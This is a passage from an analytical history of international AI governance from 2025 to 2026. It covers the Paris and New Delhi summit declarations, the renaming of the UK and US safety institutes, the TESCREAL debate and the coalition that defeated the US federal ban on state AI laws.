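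Vance did take the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments seriously. He said they had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He then warned the other delegates that partnership with such regimes never benefits a country in the long term. The warning was clearly aimed at China, and it damaged the Bletchley agenda more than the line about hand-wringing did, because cooperation that included China was one of the agenda's four parts.

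He still called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI instead of strangling it. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025) notes that American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance. They broke with it more sharply at the UN Security Council later that year.

Vance's predecessor, Kamala Harris, had widened the meaning of "AI safety", but Vance dropped the term. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 had made the change possible, and he had revoked Biden's executive order in January, so the speech announced a policy that already existed. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, credits Vance with resetting the debate. That is too generous, because the French had reduced safety to part of one theme before he arrived. Fei-Fei Li,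 a pioneer of machine learning, also welcomed the speech, calling it in The Times's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* the most forceful account of AI's present opportunities that she had heard from a head of state. Macron, speaking after Vance, agreed that Europe should cut red tape but said that without regulation people would distrust AI and end up rejecting it.

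### What Washington wanted left out

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, The Times reported on the summit's first day that the United States had insisted the joint statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* also reports that the American delegation objected to all three. Safety advocates cared most about existential risk and ethics critics about environmental impact, while many poorer countries wanted a larger role for the UN. American officials were treating the rival camps' concerns as parts of one problem, much as Andreessen had in his manifesto.

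The dates suggest that Washington did not get existential risk removed from the summit statement. The draft in Transformer's leak, from 30 January, already contained nothing about existential risk, while it referred repeatedly to the UN and had a paragraph on energy. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that officials circulated the text to member states on 7 February, for adoption at the summit, with only a "minor update in the title". The final version is almost the same as the leaked one and still mentions the UN and the environment.

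American pressure changed very little in the wording. Of the three subjects Washington wanted left out, only existential risk is absent, and it had been missing since at least 30 January. American officials may have asked before then, but Trump had taken office only ten days before that date, and France would have had to accept that demand while ignoring the other two. French officials more likely left existential risk out because they did not believe in it, as Bouverot had said in public.

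### What the signatories agreed

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) set six priorities: wider access to AI; open, ethical and safe AI; innovation without market concentration; good effects on jobs; sustainability; and international cooperation. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support public-interest AI projects. The signatories welcomed the energy observatory and called for a network of similar bodies to study AI's effects on work.

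In a three-sentence paragraph on safety, they wrote that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They did not mention thresholds for severe risk, though governments had hoped to have proposals for these by then. Bouverot thought that companies had already made plenty of commitments and that Paris should make them compatible. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group on the safety side, replied that commitments without follow-up might be "just empty words".

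The table compares the Paris text with the Bletchley Declaration.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned |
| Cybersecurity and biotechnology | Of special concern | Not mentioned |
| Bias, privacy and accountability | "critically important" | Not mentioned by name; general support for human rights |
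| Jobs | Among the areas at risk | Observatories to study the effects |
| Energy that AI uses | Not mentioned | An observatory and talks on sustainable AI |
| Market concentration | Not mentioned | Something to avoid |
| Open models | Not mentioned | A focus of the summit's "solutions" |

The Paris summit statement dropped catastrophic risk, as safety advocates complained. It also dropped bias, privacy and accountability, although the hosts said they were broadening the conversation. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it did not mention surveillance. The clearest gains were on energy, openness and market concentration. Open-source advocates and the French government had pressed the last two issues, and many ethics critics also wanted less concentrated power.

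### Who signed and who refused

Sources put the number of signatory countries at between 57 and 61. The best-documented figure is 58, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) and the French presidency's version, the AI Action Summit's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), name them all. The figure of 57 comes from an English list that the presidency issued on 11 February, which includes Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. The Times and Climate Action both count 61 countries, but neither government's copy names more than 58.

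That English list also includes 15 bodies that are not countries, among them the UN, the European consumers' organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Hugging Face. Civil-society groups had complained that they did not have an equal seat at Bletchley. A few of them signed alongside governments in Paris, but the text was not binding.

The Paris statement had 58 signatories, twice as many as the Bletchley Declaration. China signed, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, and the UK, which started the summits, did not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all supported the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list.

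The US government gave no immediate reason for not signing, Reuters reported. According to the same Times report, the Trump administration disliked the language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI and had pushed for its removal. When the draft leaked, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK's AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if Washington refused, the UK should strongly consider refusing too.

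Britain's explanation was different. Keir Starmer's spokesman said the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". On its face, this is an objection a safety advocate would make. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and during the summit he promised to go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models.

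Many people suspected that London refused to sign because it did not want to oppose Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. It was odd to refuse such a vague statement on principle, especially since the UK had signed vague statements at its own summit. London said the text contained too little about security, and it may have both believed this and wanted to stay aligned with Washington. But Washington apparently refused because the text contained too much about inclusion and sustainability, so the two refusals are not evidence of a shared turn against safety.

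### Broadening or abandonment

Some critics of Bletchley thought the Paris summit had corrected its focus. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, who are linked to Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, welcome the shift from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats towards sustainability, human rights, inclusion and the future of work. A commentary on the eTrade for all website praises the summit's support for open models and its references to the UN, which was under attack at the time. Before the summit, Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the reply to the pause letter, had said that fear of extinction drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers nothing they could act on immediately.

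Her second point fairly describes the one-sentence extinction statement, but not what governments had been doing since. Officials can already test whether a model helps with bioweapons and set a threshold for severe risk. Both measures were more concrete than most of what the signatories agreed to in Paris.

Safety advocates sharply criticised the Paris summit. Stuart Russell called its failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude", according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity" and predicted human-level AI by 2030 at the latest. The organisers had moved discussion of Bengio's report to a back room. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, said the event looked like a "French industry fair".

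The advocates' strongest complaint was that governments had broken a promise. At Seoul, governments had said they wanted proposals on severe risk by the time they met in France, but their statement in France did not discuss them. Amodei's forecast that his company's product would soon match human beings was weaker support, because it also advertised the product.

Some who defended the change of subject were still disappointed with the result. Tasioulas and his co-authors also called the summit a missed opportunity, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the safety side, noted that discussion of current harms was "notably muted" as well. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, thought the energy observatory was an important step forward but wanted stronger international efforts against both systemic risks and harms to particular groups. Governments can use an observatory to track job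 losses from AI, but it doesn't give dismissed workers any rights. If the hosts wanted to move attention from speculative dangers to real ones, they did more to reduce discussion of the speculative dangers than to increase discussion of the real ones.

The two agendas could be combined. Anderljung suggested that countries could promise to follow good safety practices in return for help with AI. Bengio said he completely embraced the organisers' wish to spread AI's benefits more widely.

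Ó hÉigeartaigh drew the opposite lesson in his RUSI commentary. He thought steering the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals would be a mistake, because a programme that mixed extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them. He wanted a separate process for safety and security, confined to the most advanced models. Such a process would not need the broad regulation that Vance had attacked, so the US government might accept it. It would also leave ethics critics without safety advocates' support for wider rules, a drawback he did not discuss. He admitted that agreement among the leading AI nations looked nearly impossible in early 2025, but thought a major security incident involving a powerful model could change that.

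## Ethics critics and accelerationists part company, 2024 to 2025

Ethics critics and accelerationists had both told governments in 2023 to worry less about extinction, but they agreed on little else. Ethics critics wanted rules for the AI systems already in use, while accelerationists wanted as few rules as possible. This disagreement mattered more from January 2025, when Donald Trump brought accelerationists into the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, became a senior policy adviser on AI. By that summer, ethics critics and many safety advocates were both opposing the administration's allies over state AI laws.

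### The TESCREAL thesis

Some ethics critics believed that safety advocates and accelerationists had never really been opponents. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued this in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page introducing their paper, they trace the goal of building AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century and accuse those pursuing AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

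TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements. Torres, who coined it, had already explained it in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Movement | Core idea | Its place in Torres's account |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example to live far longer | The "backbone" of the bundle |
| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and become many kinds of "posthuman" | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s |
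| Singularitarianism | Technology will soon advance faster than people can follow | Self-improving AI brings about the transformation |
| Cosmism | Humans will merge with technology and spread through the universe | Its manifesto is by Ben Goertzel, whom Torres credits with naming AGI |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better | Grew out of the forum LessWrong, founded in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | The Rationalists' methods applied to ethics |
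| Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously | Grew out of effective altruism in the early 2010s |

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises why Gebru and Torres treat these movements as one. All seven have close ties to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The movements also share many members and expect AI to bring either paradise or doom. Gebru and Torres find the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and some of their prejudices, among prominent members today. They add that billionaires who share the vision have funded much of the race to build AGI.

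On this view, safety advocates and accelerationists both hope that advanced AI will lead to a civilisation of enhanced or digital people spread across space, and they disagree mainly about how likely disaster is along the way. Accelerationists think it is unlikely and want to move quickly, while safety advocates fear that a badly designed machine will kill everyone first. Torres has called the visions of effective altruists and effective accelerationists "more or less identical". Andreessen described himself on Twitter for a while as a "TESCREAList".

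Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that does not depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. A company that promises a system for every task has not specified what the system is for, so nobody can design tests to decide where people should use it. Gebru and Torres conclude that trying to build AGI is inherently unsafe and that companies should build systems with a defined purpose. Their objection applies both to Anthropic's plan to build AGI carefully and to Andreessen's plan to build it fast.

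Officials can test whether a model helps people make a pathogen without listing all its other possible uses. But they can test only for dangers they have thought of, and a model that passes could still give bad advice in a hospital.

### Objections to the thesis

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan concedes that the thesis identifies a real similarity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about policy but both believe in elections. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. For example, an effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

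Torres's definition makes this mistake easy, because it counts anyone with links to more than one of the seven movements. It also poorly describes some of the best-known safety advocates. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton developed their fears after long careers building neural networks, and a reader can assess their arguments without any view on transhumanism.

The two sides also dispute how much longtermist arithmetic matters. Torres cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital people, and argues that anyone who counts them all has a reason to neglect people living now. Brennan replies that hardly anyone working on AI risk is motivated by a one-in-a-billion chance. People in the field generally expect dangerous AI within decades, so Brennan thinks their disagreement with Torres is about facts.

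Brennan is right about the people who think the danger is large and close, but the philosophy matters when the change in risk is tiny. Cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion would save about eight lives on average if only people now alive count. If Bostrom's digital people count too, it would save 10<sup>49</sup>, far more than any hospital could. A foundation's values could therefore greatly change its grants, even if they hardly affect Bengio's case for testing models.

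The claim that ideology drives the race to AGI is harder to assess. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits, but considers the ideology just as important to the race. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, has also declared AGI its goal, so the race seems able to spread well beyond the communities Torres describes. The prejudice in models can also be explained without eugenics, since *Stochastic Parrots*, by Gebru and her colleagues, had already traced it to the internet text that models learn from.

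A shared outlook also does not reliably predict people's policy positions. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. This puts Torres on the same side as Yudkowsky on a ban, even though a historian of ideas might group Yudkowsky with Andreessen.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on the thesis to make a narrower complaint that is easier to check. Companies' safety frameworks list the risks that oblige them to act, and discrimination is generally not among them. The complaint is fair whatever one thinks of the movements' origins, though Nvidia's framework is one exception. It sends "unlawful discrimination at scale" to an AI ethics committee for review.

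### After Paris

Many ethics critics had wanted governments to stop talking about extinction, and governments did so at the Paris summit in February 2025. Critics disagreed about whether to celebrate. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025). He thought politicians had been embarrassed to endorse science fiction and afraid to dismiss it, so they had adopted the vague term "AI safety". He called the summit a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all".

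MacCarthy wanted governments to keep testing models. He considered bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation real risks of the models themselves, and praised the British and American institutes for jointly assessing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. He therefore supported much of the Bletchley agenda, although he welcomed the end of its name. He also wanted testing institutes to assess bias, because a business that buys a biased model may be unable to fix it, and said it would be "unfortunate" if governments downgraded bias along with existential risk.

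Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who lead the AI Now Institute and attended the summit as delegates, were much less pleased. They had hoped it would interrupt the enthusiasm for AI, but saw the "false urgency" of an arms race taking over. They argued that talk of a race helped a few companies gather power and drew attention away from how people were using AI, which they summed up as surveillance, control and job replacement. They were now applying a version of the distraction argument to the race with China, which accelerationists were using to oppose regulation.

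The critics' demands were also incompatible with the accelerationists' programme. Summit participants usually proposed retraining in response to job losses, but the critics wanted workers to decide whether and how employers use AI, and to share the gains. They also wanted limits on data centres and objected to the prominence of military AI on the agenda. They supported French plans for open, public-interest AI but expected them to fail unless governments also tackled the dominance of a few firms.

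Stone (2025), in *Paris Just Hosted a Major AI Summit*, was more hopeful about those plans. He rejected the choice between "innovation" and "regulation" and wanted governments to build AI as they had built other public infrastructure. He thought the summit's best result was Current AI, a partnership with an initial $400 million for open models, datasets and auditing tools. Accelerationists might welcome the open models but would be unlikely to want the state to own them.

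### New names for the safety institutes

MacCarthy's worry about bias had already proved justified in Britain. On 14 February, three days after the summit, the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The ministry said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025). Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change disappointing. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned. As its main testing body stopped focusing on bias, the government also signed a deal with Anthropic to help transform public services, according to Meyer's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025).

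Ten days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025) that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that deciding what counts as bias was not central to its work. Other parts of his ministry would deal with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge programme. His account understates the change, because Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would study social harms. The programme was also a weak substitute for the institute, since supporting new remedies for bias does not give anyone access to an unreleased model to test for it.

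Kyle kept much more of what safety advocates wanted. The institute would test whether open and closed models from any country could help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work with the interior ministry to study criminal misuse. He also cited Bengio's report to warn that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said the country must not ignore them. The change therefore removed bias but kept loss of control, although ethics critics had spent two years arguing that bias was the more urgent problem.

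AI Now's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) also criticises the UK institute's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military and security uses of frontier models. It argues that these uses are dangerous because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack. This is a safety argument about present systems, and many safety advocates would agree with it.

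In March 2025 the agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its research partners, and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. On 3 June the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

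Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and oppose foreign rules that burdened American companies. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had reason to encourage the administration to keep testing. Still, the list of risks supports his reading on misuse.

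The White House was harsher towards the issues the ethics critics raised. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. Trump also signed an order against "woke AI". Kraus traces this to a suspicion among some Republicans that people who talk about "AI safety" are often promoting progressive causes under another name. In April, Senator Ted Cruz had accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around race and gender.

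In 2023, Kamala Harris broadened the meaning of "AI safety" to include bias and disinformation, as ethics critics wanted. After Republicans took power, the broader meaning gave them a reason to distrust the whole subject, including tests for bioweapons risks. Some safety advocates therefore had a new incentive to talk about national security and keep their distance from ethics critics.

### The fight over state laws

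The two groups then opposed the same proposal in Congress. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

Supporters argued that start-ups could not comply with fifty sets of rules and that the United States would fall behind China. These were reasonable arguments for a single national law, but the bill did not contain one, so states would have lost their rules while Congress decided whether to replace them.

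The ban drew a coalition of opponents because it was so broad. It applied to "automated decision systems," which covered the software that ethics critics worried about, and to "AI models," which covered the systems that safety advocates wanted to regulate. The table gives examples of what each group stood to lose.

| Group | Law or bill at risk |
|---|---|
| Ethics critics | Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as hiring, lending and housing |
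| Safety advocates | New York's RAISE bill, which would require large developers to plan for catastrophic risks |
| Unions and artists | Limits on automated management, and Tennessee's law protecting performers' voices |
| Child-protection groups | Rules for companion chatbots, such as New York's requirement to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts |

More than 100 organisations, including civil rights groups and tech workers' unions, signed a letter against the ban in May. Two days later Kak testified against it at a House hearing. A witness from the R Street Institute, which had praised JD Vance's speech in Paris, defended the ban at the same hearing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, from the safety side, and Common Sense Media, on behalf of children, also campaigned against it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year ban too blunt and proposed a national transparency rule for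 AI companies. The groups opposing the ban all wanted states to remain free to act, so they did not need to agree about extinction.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties also opposed a federal moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors, who disliked losing power to Washington. Kraus reports that Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat who had signed his state's AI law, now supported one.

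In the Senate, Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband so that it could stay in a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that the ban would endanger children and her state's musicians. She and Cruz agreed on 29 June to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, provided those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Campaigners replied that companies could use this condition to challenge the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, and in the early hours of 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

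Senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once he knew he had lost, and some senators who opposed this ban would have accepted a different one. Blackburn's withdrawal of support was decisive, and she withdrew it because she was concerned about children, artists and the lack of a federal law. Such concerns seem to have mattered more to the Republicans who sank the ban than biased algorithms or catastrophic risk did. The coalition still helped by showing that the objections came from far beyond one party or camp.

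### The White House and Anthropic

After this defeat, Sacks accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that harmed start-ups. He was replying to an October 2025 essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people were right to be somewhat afraid of the systems his industry was building.

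Andreessen and Yann LeCun had made this argument in 2023, but now it came from the White House. Sacks's one good piece of evidence was that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53. Anthropic already published a safety framework of the kind the law required, so complying might cost it less than it would cost some rivals.

The rest of the charge is weak. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Amodei pointed out in his reply, so they cover Anthropic but almost no start-ups. Bruce Yandle's warning sign was a rule that is stricter for newcomers than for existing firms, and SB 53 is the reverse. Anthropic also could not have caused most of the frenzy, because state legislators introduced about a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them on deepfakes, chatbots and government use of AI. Sacks's position on state laws was also closer than Anthropic's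 to that of the industry's larger companies, several of which had lobbied for the ban.

Anthropic and the investors around Trump all wanted to build AGI, so on Gebru and Torres's account their quarrel was within a single camp. But the quarrel decided which laws would protect people in the meantime, and on those laws the ethics critics had more to fear from Sacks than from Clark.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass a ban, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's law, one of the most important state laws to the ethics critics, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. The White House had also accused a safety-minded company of fear-mongering before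 the order.

### Who would work with whom

Encode is the clearest example of a group that changed allies. Sneha Revanur, then a teenager, founded it in 2020 to oppose a Californian plan to replace cash bail with risk-assessment algorithms, which critics considered racially biased. It later sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, both bills about catastrophic risk, and campaigned against the federal ban. Its leaders evidently thought opposing biased algorithms was compatible with regulating models that might help terrorists.

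Most groups moved less. Kak and the safety advocates opposed the same ban, but AI Now did not adopt their fears about loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this sort of arrangement "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but pursue separate agendas. They see it as a good way to build a broad coalition, but warn that it leaves deep disagreements unresolved. They favour working on problems both fields already have. Teaching a model human values, for instance, requires a technical method from safety research and an answer to the ethics critics' question of whose values to teach.

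Gebru and Torres opposed working with a company like Anthropic. They saw making AGI safe as part of the problem and thought cooperation would lend respectability to a project they wanted to stop. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR took a similar view in their May 2025 book *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of doom as another form of hype.

In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Michele Loi, Müller and Spielkamp took long-term risks seriously and were willing to borrow forecasting methods, but said genuine dialogue was impossible while longtermists gave extinction overwhelming weight. They also suspected that companies liked longtermism because it focused on risks that did not threaten their profits. The companies' lobbying against SB 1047 counts against this, since they would have had little reason to fight a catastrophic-risk bill that cost them nothing. AlgorithmWatch's better argument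 was that longtermists neglect slower routes to disaster. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat. A safety advocate could accept this argument and still fear rogue AI.

Safety researchers had their own reasons to keep away from AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller report that they commonly complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to implement. The complaint is unfair to proposals such as audits and data documentation, which are quite specific. Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers mentioned the other field more often than ethics papers did, about 40% compared with 25%, though usually only in passing.

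Just before the Paris summit, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Stuart Russell, tried to bring the safety and ethics fields together at its first conference, also in Paris. In October the Future of Life Institute gathered a different alliance behind a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe and public support for it. The signatories ranged from Bengio and Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The institute had good reason to want Bannon's support, since he had also opposed the ban on state AI laws, but his name may have put off ethics critics who had spent the year fighting Trump's policies.

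The alliance over state laws was also easier to hold together against a ban that offered nothing in return. Anthropic said it would prefer one national standard to many state ones. If Congress offered strict federal tests for frontier models in exchange for overriding state laws, safety advocates might be tempted to accept, but ethics critics would lose Colorado's protections against discrimination and gain very little.

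## New Delhi and the AI incidents of 2026

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley, the first in the global South. The organisers took up a criticism of the Bletchley agenda from developing countries, which wanted access to the technology and a say in what the summits discussed. This criticism had little to do with whether machines could escape control. Many of these countries worried more about missing out on AI than about its dangers.

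### The view from developing countries

Kenya and Nigeria attended the Bletchley summit, but the UK, South Korea and France hosted the first three summits and largely chose the subjects. In Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society calls it a flaw that safety work has historically done little to include the global South. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, agrees that mainstream debate has neglected southern expertise. Adams wants more safety research, and she and several partners used the New Delhi summit to launch a network for it in countries that usually have little say.

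The complaint about access is a greater challenge to the Bletchley agenda. According to Transformer, only the United States and China can develop frontier models, and most other countries depend on decisions made there. These other governments have little influence over how carefully OpenAI trains its next model. They can do more about whether their hospitals and schools can afford AI, so they may sensibly spend their diplomats' time on that.

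But a country without data centres is still exposed to other countries' mistakes. A virus designed with an AI model's help would spread in Kenya too, and poorer health systems would probably cope worse with it. Countries excluded from decisions about frontier AI therefore have good reason to demand a seat in safety talks rather than to end them.

Marc Andreessen had also warned against missing out on AI's benefits. But he wanted governments not to interfere with AI development, whereas countries that lack computing power usually need somebody to pay for it.

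### India's summit

Abhishek Singh, one of the lead organisers, told Transformer that the summit had three main goals: using AI to empower people and promote innovation, presenting India as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and spreading access to computing power, data and algorithms. The second goal was commercial, and France had similarly used its own summit to attract investment. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the investment boost at $200 billion.

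The New Delhi organisers divided the work among seven groups, which they called chakras. Only one, chaired by Brazil and Japan, covered safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley. Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which organises international discussions on the subject, worried that so many themes would dilute what Bletchley had started. Singh replied that the agenda was "quite wide and comprehensive" and still included the safety of frontier models, which was more than the French organisers had offered.

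Singh also said that conversations had "moved on from Bletchley Park" because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". Two years without a catastrophe is weak evidence against the risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year, which would alarm most governments, two years would pass without one about 98% of the time. The warnings also mostly concerned future models. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had said a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

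### What the signatories agreed

The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The signatories came closest when they noted that understanding "potential security aspects" remained important and recognised the value of "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

The two words were already missing from the revised draft that officials circulated on 10 February, before ministers arrived. That draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text, so the summit itself changed very little, as in Paris.

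The table compares the declaration with what the various camps had asked for since 2023.

| Demand | Closest wording in New Delhi |
|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic misuse and loss of control | "potential security aspects"; a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Protection from bias and surveillance | None |
| A say for workers in how employers use AI | Retraining and "AI workforce development" |
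| Limits on the power of a few companies | None |
| Freedom to release open models | Support for "open-source AI applications", "where appropriate" |
| Less energy use | "energy efficient AI systems" |
| Affordable access to AI | A "voluntary and non-binding" charter |

Ethics critics did even worse than in Paris, where governments had at least mentioned human rights and market concentration. Developing countries had their main concern recognised, but nobody promised them any computing power.

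An Indian embassy's copy of the New Delhi Declaration lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. India's state broadcaster counted 88 endorsers at the summit's close in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and later counts reach 91. The endorsers include China and Russia, as well as the United States and the UK, which had refused to sign in Paris. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, attributes this breadth to the lack of firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. The United States could accept a text about spreading AI more easily than one about restraining it, and the declaration also left American companies free to decide who got their models.

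The non-binding promise of access soon proved weak. In June the US government blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Emmanuel Macron explored ways to provide the models through "trusted partners". The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, warned in *Dependance Day* that high costs, national security claims and the technological race now threatened the promise of AI for all that governments had made in Paris and New Delhi.

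If the US government can cut off France's access to AI models, it can also cut off Kenya's. Safety advocates may reply that some models are too dangerous to share widely, but a rule based on nationality protects America's lead at least as directly as it prevents misuse, since it would give a careless American firm access that it denies to a careful foreign hospital.

### Who got the main stage

India opened the summit to people without invitations and recorded 600,000 participants. However, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes how little this helped the ethics critics. Alondra Nelson, who had spoken at Macron's dinner a year earlier, spoke this time on a panel in a distant room during the summit's last session. She complained that civil-society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the heads of big technology companies attended,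 and that the summit's dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

Karen Hao, who spoke on the same panel and had written a critical book about OpenAI, warned that companies were taking over the vocabulary of the debate. She said that Sam Altman supported "regulation" but meant voluntary standards. The wording of the declaration shows that governments asked little of companies, which supports her concern, but it does not show what Altman meant.

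Safety researchers and critics of AI's present harms, who had competed for governments' attention in 2023, increasingly met at side events. Both groups were now outside the main programme, so less discussion of catastrophic risk at the summit did not leave more room for bias or labour exploitation.

The distraction argument was still in use, but now by a company chief against his competitors. On 20 February Arthur Mensch of Mistral told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that American executives' warnings about extreme risks were "mostly distraction tactics". He also called those risks "still science fiction", according to Le Monde's report, *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. Altman had just proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the one for atomic energy, and Dario Amodei had published a long essay on dangers including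 biological weapons.

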